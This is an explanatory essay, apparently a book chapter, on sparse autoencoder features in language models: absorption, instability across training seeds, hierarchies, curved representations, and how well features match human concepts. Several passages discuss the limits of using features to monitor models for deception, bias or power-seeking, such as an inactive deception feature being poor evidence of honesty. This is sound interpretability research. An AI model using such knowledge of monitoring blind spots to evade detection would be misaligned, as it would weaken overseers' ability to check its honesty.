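A tidy dictionary would have a feature for each direction, and both would be active on a division by zero. But the sparsity penalty can be lower if the second feature points along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), and does the whole job by itself:

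| | Tidy dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a misspelled variable | "Code error" at 1 | "Code error" at 1 |
| Active on a division by zero | "Code error" at 1, "division by zero" at 1 | "Division by zero" at 1.41 |
| Penalty for a division by zero | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activity exactly, if we ignore shrinkage. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, suitable reading weights, here (1, −1), keep the general feature inactive on (1, 1). The feature would still respond to misspelled variables and look like a general error detector, but it would miss every division by zero. The model still has the information that something is wrong, but the dictionary now includes it in the direction of the other feature, whose label, "division by zero", doesn't show this.

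Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *A is for Absorption* and reproduced it with four made-up features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made the second feature occur only alongside the first, but just as often as before. The autoencoder's version of the first feature stopped responding whenever the second was present.

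They also found a case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to most words that start with S but not to "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much to that direction. Ablating the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

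Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other groups, and changing the size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser autoencoders. Researchers calculate these rates by comparing features with classifiers they trained to detect a concept, so the rates depend on the assumption that the model has a direction for the concept as people define it.

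Sonnet's code error feature does activate on division by zero, so absorption has not made it miss that case. It could still miss others, because Templeton and colleagues suspect that Sonnet has separate features for different kinds of error, and general and specific features that occur together cause absorption. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most to anyone who needs a feature to track all cases of bias or deception.

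### Which concepts get a feature

The 34M dictionary has features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, so it clearly leaves out much of the information in Sonnet. To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They counted how often each name appears in text similar to the autoencoder's training data.

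Common concepts usually had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. The point at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have one was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

where a live feature is one that isn't dead. For the three dictionaries, this works out at roughly one appearance per 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features before you could expect it to have one for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens.

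The team could only do this for concepts whose name is a single word with few other meanings. Even then the counts contained errors, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Counting words hardly works at all for secrecy, because a search for "secret" finds secret recipes and misses sentences like "Don't tell Anna".

Many passages describe one person keeping something from another, but they range over surprise parties, mergers, affairs and covert operations. We can't tell from the rule whether a dictionary would have one feature for all of these or a separate feature for each common kind. Splitting suggests that a larger dictionary would have more of the separate features, and absorption suggests that these could keep the general feature from activating on some of the passages it should cover. So a larger dictionary is not necessarily better for finding an abstract idea.

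Several features together can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A rare kind of secrecy might likewise appear only as a combination of features, none of which has "secrecy" in its label.

### A tally of safety features

If a larger dictionary mostly adds detail, the important features of a smaller one should reappear in it in some form. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* checked this with 22 safety-related features Anthropic had listed for the 1M dictionary. By its count, only 7 had a related feature in the 34M dictionary. It matched "Villainous plots to take over the world" with "Expressions of desire to seize power", for instance, but found no match for phishing, betrayal or spying on someone. It concluded that even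 if Claude had one feature that would solve AI alignment, finding it might come down to luck in training.

A commenter replied that Anthropic never meant its lists to be complete. The commenter estimated an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing features in the 34M dictionary, if given access to Anthropic's map of it. The critic accepted that the lists might be incomplete but wondered how Anthropic had chosen the features, since some seemed too neatly paired to have come from random checking.

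The commenter was probably right. Anthropic's paper describes a 34M feature for scam emails, which is close to phishing, and one for treacherous turns, which is close to betrayal. The tally is therefore weak evidence that features disappear. It also compares dictionaries of different sizes, so a feature that split into several narrower ones could easily seem to have disappeared.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

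A cleaner test keeps the size fixed and changes only the random seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this with two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, for one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

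The features come out in no particular order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature in one dictionary a different partner in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the reading weights and once on the directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

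Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. The researchers then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia model, and on average about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Any single dictionary therefore probably lacks some easily interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss having many low points that training can settle into.

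Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Most of the experiments used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest activations for each token. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, an older type that Anthropic used for Sonnet, were more stable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured the difference on GPT-2, with 16,384 features per dictionary. A feature was "stable" if a similar direction reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and "unstable" if one reappeared in at most 5%.

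| Type | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

This is encouraging for Sonnet's three features, and so are the study's findings about content. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active.

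Sonnet's smallest dictionary has 64 times as many features as the GPT-2 dictionaries, and its largest has about 2,000 times as many. If overlap keeps falling as dictionaries grow, it would be lower for Sonnet than the GPT-2 figures.

Researchers can't infer that features are stable from how well an autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activity almost as well as the reference did, but only 2% of the features closely matched between the two. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

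### What counts as the same feature

These percentages depend on how one compares features. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. They measure how similar the activations f and g of two features are with

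average of f × g / √(average of f² × average of g²)

which is 1 if the two are always active in the same proportion and 0 if they are never active on the same token.

When a feature splits, the choice of similarity measure can determine whether a researcher reports that it survived or disappeared. If the San Francisco feature split into eleven features that kept its direction, were never active at the same time, and each accounted for an eleventh of its average squared activation, all eleven would be identical to the original by direction. By activation, each would have a similarity of √(1/11), or about 0.30, to the original, and any two of the eleven would have a similarity of 0 to each other.

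### Features made of other features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked more directly whether features are basic, or "canonical", units. They defined a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, the researchers used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The reconstruction improved if the feature added new information, and got worse if it duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Features whose directions resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were of this kind, including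 one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the researchers never reached a size at which new features stopped appearing.

Researchers tested whether features can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first's 49,152 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

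The researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which can favour one combined feature over two separate ones, as in the earlier example of nursing and women. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. An autoencoder with enough features will tend to learn the nine, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

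Sonnet's gender bias feature might be a combination like this, since it comes from the largest dictionary and its examples bring together women or men, jobs and numbers. No one has published an attempt to split it into simpler features. Even if it can be split, those features might not fully account for it, because the 2,304 units explained only 55% of the variance in the GPT-2 directions, and "scientist" and "Germany" leave out much of what the Einstein feature contains.

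### Hierarchies

Some newer autoencoders try to prevent absorption by arranging features in a hierarchy, with general ones above specific ones. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of autoencoder in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* The comparison used models' representations of images, so the results may not carry over to text.

The researchers argue that in a good hierarchy, "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is, and usually at least as strongly. They looked for pairs like this by measuring how often one feature was active when another was. Even an ordinary autoencoder produced sensible groups, but most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The best one put chickens and angels under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. The autoencoder also put swimming pools and billiard tables under a single "pool" feature,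 because the image model had learned from text as well as pictures.

Absorption persisted in a milder form. When a general and a specific feature were both active, the general one tended to respond more weakly when the specific one responded more strongly. An alarm that relied on the general feature could therefore give its weakest signal in the clearest cases. One type of autoencoder lets specific features be active only when their general ones are, but the features it learned made little sense as general and specific concepts. Grandien and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept less sparsity to get a usable hierarchy.

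### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, years, colours and temperatures. The days form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday, and the colours lie on a curved surface. Both shapes are examples of manifolds. The model uses these shapes in producing its answers. When the researchers moved its activity gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, its answers also changed smoothly.

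A loop lies in a plane, so two numbers are enough to give a day's position on it. An autoencoder could use a small, fixed group of features for that plane, a separate feature for each day, or a few features that cover overlapping stretches of the loop. All of these can reconstruct the loop well, and nothing about the loop makes one of them the right choice.

The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues tested used many partly redundant features, each active over a limited part of the shape. For calendar years, some features responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active again every ten years.

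This could explain much of the instability between runs, since two autoencoders may divide the same surface differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found this pattern in GPT-2, where individual unstable features seldom reappeared in other runs, but the region they covered together did. The surface's curvature could also explain why steering with one feature is often clumsy, since moving in a straight line takes the activity off the surface.

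It isn't known whether Sonnet represents secrecy or gender bias as a surface. Abstract ideas can be represented this way, since the researchers' automatic search found surfaces for political bias and for the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Secrecy also comes in degrees, from tact to a cover-up. If Sonnet does represent it as a surface, "the secrecy feature" covers one patch of that surface, and a feature from another autoencoder might cover a different patch.

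### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activity, rather than a full list of the features the model uses. Two dictionaries of the same model can differ and both be accurate. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Bhalla and colleagues add that a good reconstruction must preserve the shape of the model's representations, even if it spreads each shape over many features.

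This defence works well for claims about what a feature does. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the code error feature, Sonnet invented an error message, which showed that Sonnet's later layers respond to that direction. This would be true even if no other dictionary contained the feature.

The features an autoencoder finds can't reliably show that something is absent from a model. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and so check, for example, that it would never lie. An autoencoder can't provide such a list if training it with another random seed would have produced different features. For the same reason, an inactive deception feature is poor evidence that a model is being honest.

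Training several dictionaries reduces the problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary was far more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. This method takes several times as much computing, which is a serious obstacle for a dictionary of 34 million features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends a less demanding step, reporting how stable the features are alongside how well they reconstruct the model's activity. Templeton and colleagues presented only one dictionary of each size, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the features for code errors, gender bias and secrecy would reappear in a second run.

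## How the features compare with human concepts

Even if the secrecy feature reappeared in every run, it might not match what people mean by secrecy. A feature, or a group of features, could match a human concept on at least three levels.

| Level | Birds | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Same boundaries | A penguin is a bird and a bat isn't | A cover-up is a secret, but a broken lift that nobody has noticed isn't |
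| Same typical members | A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin | A hidden affair is probably a more typical secret than a juror's vote |
| Same way of combining ideas | A yellow bird is still a bird | An open secret is hardly a secret at all |

A model could match people at one level but not another. For example, it might sort every animal correctly without treating robins as better examples of birds than penguins.

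The psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied typicality in the 1970s. People consistently rate some members of a category as better examples than others, such as oranges over squash as fruit. If a category were just a list of properties that all its members share, a penguin would be as good an example of a bird as a robin. Rosch's prototype theory holds that people organise a category around its best examples. A rival account, exemplar theory, holds that people store individual instances of a category and compare new things with those. In 1978, McCloskey and Glucksberg found that membership is also a matter of degree, so that a dress is clearly clothing but a sticking plaster is less clearly so.

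A single feature could represent typicality by how strongly it activates. This is one explanation Templeton and colleagues give for weak activations on loosely related text.

### The neighbours of the internal conflict feature

Anthropic's own evidence for a match comes from comparing how close features are to each other with how similar people find the ideas they represent. If Sonnet organises ideas roughly as people do, features with similar directions should represent similar ideas. The main abstract example is the group of features near the internal conflict feature (1M/284095), which made Claude admit it couldn't forget a word.

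Besides trade-offs, opposing principles and guilt, Anthropic's announcement lists neighbouring features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" (a problem whose own rules block every solution). Anthropic concluded that the model organises concepts in a way that corresponds "at least somewhat" to human notions of similarity, and suggested that this might be why Claude is good at analogies and metaphors.

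The list is impressive because a breakup and a logical inconsistency have almost no vocabulary in common. Their similarity is abstract, in that both involve two things that don't fit together. But people chose which neighbourhoods to explore and then described what they saw, and someone who looks for a common theme among a feature's neighbours will usually find one. Templeton and colleagues say that this neighbourhood doesn't separate cleanly into clusters, so the observer has some freedom to decide where one theme ends and another begins.

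For a stricter test, researchers could ask people to rate how similar pairs of ideas are before showing them the map. The ratings would show, for example, whether people consider guilt closer to trade-offs or to shame. Researchers could then compare the ratings with the features' cosine similarities. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports such a test.

The maps can also mislead, because researchers often draw them with UMAP, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can separate close neighbours or push unrelated features together. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a second kind of map, a graph that links overlapping groups of features, and used it to compare features from Gemma 2 2B with 1,448 everyday concepts that people had sorted into 53 categories.

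Yan and colleagues found some groupings of features that look quite human. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in the early layers but formed separate groups in the deeper ones. A small group at the border between food and animals contained sugar, honey and bees. But a search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, and their nearest neighbour was "wolf", which a person would associate with foxes but not with a television channel. Academic subjects separated less clearly than everyday objects, which they attribute to the subjects being more abstract.

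These are selected examples. The team found the features by matching their automatic labels to the names of the concepts, so a feature with a wrong label ends up in the wrong category.

Cosine similarity may also miss distinctions that matter to people. An aeroplane has wings because of the kind of thing it is, whereas it merely tends to have passengers. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) reports that cosine similarities in six older language models hardly reflected this difference once the researchers controlled for how common each property is. GPT-4's answers did reflect it when the researchers asked directly whether such statements were true. GPT-3.5's answers barely did, so some of the improvement probably comes from GPT-4 being a better model. Still, a low similarity score doesn't prove that a model can't draw the distinction.

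### Boundaries without typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using human ratings from older psychology studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The study tested more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). It used the models' full, or "dense", activity instead of sparse features.

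To test boundaries, the team grouped the items by the similarity of their vectors, using as many groups as there were human categories. They then measured how well the groups matched the categories with adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (MI − MI expected by chance) / (upper limit of MI − MI expected by chance)

Mutual information (MI) measures how much you learn about an item's category from knowing its group. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 1 if the groups match the categories perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

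All the models did better than chance, with an average AMI of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and even word vectors that predate modern language models came close to the newer models' best scores. Much of the information needed to recover these boundaries must therefore be available from simple patterns in which words occur together.

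To test typicality, the team calculated the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared the resulting ranking with the human one using Spearman's correlation, which for n items without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rank four birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, owl, penguin, while the model's similarities give owl, robin, penguin, sparrow. The differences in rank are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so Σ d² is 10 and ρ is 1 − 60/60 = 0. The model has put all four animals in the right category, but its ranking tells you nothing about which ones people find typical.

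Most of the real correlations were below 0.2. One BERT model reached 0.38, while most of the models designed to generate text were below 0.15. The layers that best recovered boundaries generally captured typicality less well than the vectors the model starts from.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information aggressively and lose nuance that people keep. They support this with a score that adds the information needed to specify an item's group to the spread of items within each group. The models' groups scored better than human categories. However, k-means, the method that formed the groups, works by reducing that spread, which gives the models an advantage. By contrast, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) report in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same efficiency principle that shapes human ones, although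 some leading models ended up with simpler category systems.

### The same test with sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to make a model's concepts easier to see, so their features might match human categories better than dense activity does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which features were active on it. They then compared words using Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure that Karne used for translations. It is the number of features active on both words divided by the number active on either.

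The table shows the AMI for each model's best layer. The last column gives the best result from any dictionary available for that model.

| Model | Dense activity | Best result from features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
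| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

The features did slightly better than dense activity in the three largest Gemma models. However, they had more chances to do better there, because each Gemma model had six types of dictionary, which differed in size and sparsity. Only four of the 35 combinations of model and dictionary type did better than dense activity. Overall, the features recovered human boundaries about as well as dense activity in the Gemma models and worse in the others.

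The scores also depend heavily on the method. For the vectors a model starts with, before any layer has processed them, Bolik and colleagues found AMI scores of 0.06 to 0.12, while Shani and colleagues reported an average of about 0.45. The two teams used different clustering methods and only some of the same models, so it is safer to compare scores within one study than between the two.

The correlations between feature overlap and human typicality ratings varied around zero in most categories. Those for crime, one of the less concrete categories, were more extreme but not consistently positive or negative. Some of this variation may be noise from small categories. One of Rosch's data sets has just 48 items in eight categories, or about six per category, so changing the rank of one or two items can change the correlation a lot.

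The features' rankings were much closer to those from the model's own dense activity. You would expect this if the autoencoder described the model accurately and the model didn't represent robins as especially typical birds, because a more interpretable description of the activity can't add typicality that the activity doesn't contain.

But the test could also have missed typicality. Bolik and colleagues counted only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. A "bird" feature with an activation of 10 on "robin" and 3 on "penguin" would match human typicality well, yet it would count the same for both words. So it remains untested whether features respond most strongly to central examples, a possibility Templeton and colleagues raised.

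### A yellow shovel

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if features simply added up, the word "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should keep all the features it had on its own and gain some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. They looked only at the features active on the noun.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five features are active on "shovel": tools, digging, gardens, metal objects and building work. On the same word in "yellow shovel", the active features are tools, digging, gardens, yellow things and toys. Three features appear in both sets, and there are seven different features in total, so the Jaccard similarity is

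J = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

Two of the original five features are gone, so the loss is 2/5, or 40%. If the phrase had kept all five and added only "yellow things", the similarity would have been 5/6, or about 0.83, and the loss would have been zero.

In the real experiment, adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and the share of features switched off tended to be higher in later layers.

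The model had probably already used the information from many of the missing features before they became inactive, since about 60% of those missing in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M had been active at an earlier layer. Absorption by more specific features doesn't seem to be the main reason features go missing, because dictionaries designed to reduce it lost features at similar rates. Interference between features may contribute. Bolik and colleagues found that adding random feature directions to the activity also switched off many features in some layers, but the pattern across layers didn't match the one for real adjectives.

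It's less clear that the result shows a difference from human concepts. Bolik and colleagues had no human raters in this experiment and assumed that adding an adjective doesn't change a person's idea of a shovel. But combining concepts can change what people consider typical. For example, a goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it's neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. In the invented example, "toys" replaces "metal objects", and a person who hears "yellow shovel" might also picture a plastic one on a beach. Losing the "metal objects" feature could then be a sign of human-like understanding. To find out, researchers would have to ask people which properties they still associate with the shovel.

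Abstract ideas make this harder, because some adjectives change whether the noun applies. An alleged lie may not be a lie, for example, although a white lie still is. A good secrecy feature should stay active on "state secret" but perhaps only weakly on "open secret", since an open secret is widely known.

Bolik and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to paraphrases or more abstract relationships. Most of the nouns in both experiments name concrete things. The main model, Gemma 3 270M, is very small, although checks on models of up to 27 billion parameters gave broadly similar results. Both experiments compared whole sets of features, and a set can change a great deal while one feature in it, such as "tools", stays active. The results therefore don't show that any particular feature fails to match its label.

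### Abstract ideas and human answers

Researchers have compared models with people on abstract ideas too, mostly without sparse autoencoders. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) had 21 models list properties and situations associated with 293 abstract nouns, using the instructions from an earlier study of people. For "art", someone might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations.

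For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category. They correlated the models' shares with people's across the nouns and averaged the four correlations. The best model reached about 0.38, whereas two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

The models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. To take an invented example, a person asked about secrecy might mention the fear of being found out, while a model might be more likely to answer "confidential". Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

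The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations, which may have widened the gap. But the second experiment found a similar gap, and changing the prompt or the number of answers didn't close it. When Chlapanis and colleagues had two people re-sort the answers of three leading models, the correlation rose by only 0.014 on average.

The models did much better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour and taste. The best model's correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.1 below the human level. The models therefore have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when answering freely.

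Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this knowledge in the sparse features of two Gemma 3 models. They found features whose activity followed human dimensions such as "sensorimotor" and "social". Steering with these features led the models to list more properties of the matching kind. So a feature can match a human dimension quite well even when the model's free answers are unlike a person's.

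Emotions show a closer match to human concepts. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) introduces research on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Hollowell (2026) repeated part of this work on Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. This version of Gemma had not been trained as an assistant, so such training couldn't have caused any match.

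The method uses average directions instead of sparse features. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activity over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in emotionally neutral dialogue. Hollowell then found the two directions along which the resulting vectors differed most, and compared each with people's ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions.

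| What people rated | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (how pleasant the emotion is) | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Arousal (how intense or excited it is) | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The correlation with human ratings was stable for valence. For arousal, it appeared only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated.

Part of the match was already present in the vectors for single tokens before any layer had processed them, with a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Much of the model's information about how pleasant an emotion is seems to come from individual words, while its information about how intense the emotion is seems to come from context.

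The emotion vectors fit human ratings fairly well as a group, but someone who labelled them by their most active tokens would often get them wrong. At least 52% of the vectors had their highest activation on a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even in documents that contained the name of the emotion, activation peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also compared models with people, using 213 emotion words, and found that models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without that training. But none of these studies asked people to judge examples of secrecy or gender bias. Emotions may be an unusually easy case, because two dimensions capture so much of how people compare them. For secrecy, researchers could ask people to rate a hundred short texts, from surprise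 parties to cover-ups, on how good an example of a secret each one is, and compare the ratings with the feature's activations.

### Concepts without a name

All of these tests start from human concepts, so they can't find a concept that only the model has. Such concepts may well exist, because people have words mainly for things they often need to talk about, and nothing in the training of a language model or an autoencoder requires what it learns to match those words.

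People can understand a concept they have no word for, though. English has no single word for everything that activates Sonnet's transit infrastructure feature, but "a way through" describes it fairly well. People could recognise pleasure at someone else's misfortune before English borrowed the word "Schadenfreude" for it.

Other features group things that people normally wouldn't, probably just because their names are spelled alike. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on a model that turns sentences into vectors for search. One feature responds to Ajax the Dutch football club, Ajax the warship and Ajax the Greek hero. Another responds to Rosetta, a piece of software, and to Rosemont Elementary, a school.

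The best candidates for nameless concepts are features that nobody can describe. Shin and Kim had GPT-4o-mini read the ten sentences that activated a feature most and mark the feature "Unlabelable" if the sentences had nothing clear in common. Such a feature might represent a real concept that the labelling model failed to recognise, but it might also be a mixture of unrelated things or a product of poor training. Ten sentences aren't enough to tell which.

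The shovel experiment gives a faint hint that some features are hard to describe. The features that disappeared when an adjective was added tended to have slightly less accurate automatic labels than those that stayed active. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the missing features may depend more on context, or may represent something about what the model does next that is hard to put into words. They call this weak evidence, and the differences were often within the margin of error.

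Published examples are also a biased sample. Researchers usually present features they can label, so the features people read about will look more like human concepts than the dictionary as a whole does.

It would be better to study these features without labels. Tian and colleagues did something similar when they showed a language model texts that activate a feature and asked it for more like them. Researchers could give people the same task, or have them sort new texts by whether they belong with the examples. If people could do this reliably for a feature that none of them could name, the feature would probably represent a concept that people can learn but have no word for. If they failed while the feature still had a consistent effect on the model's output, that would be better evidence of a concept that people don't share.
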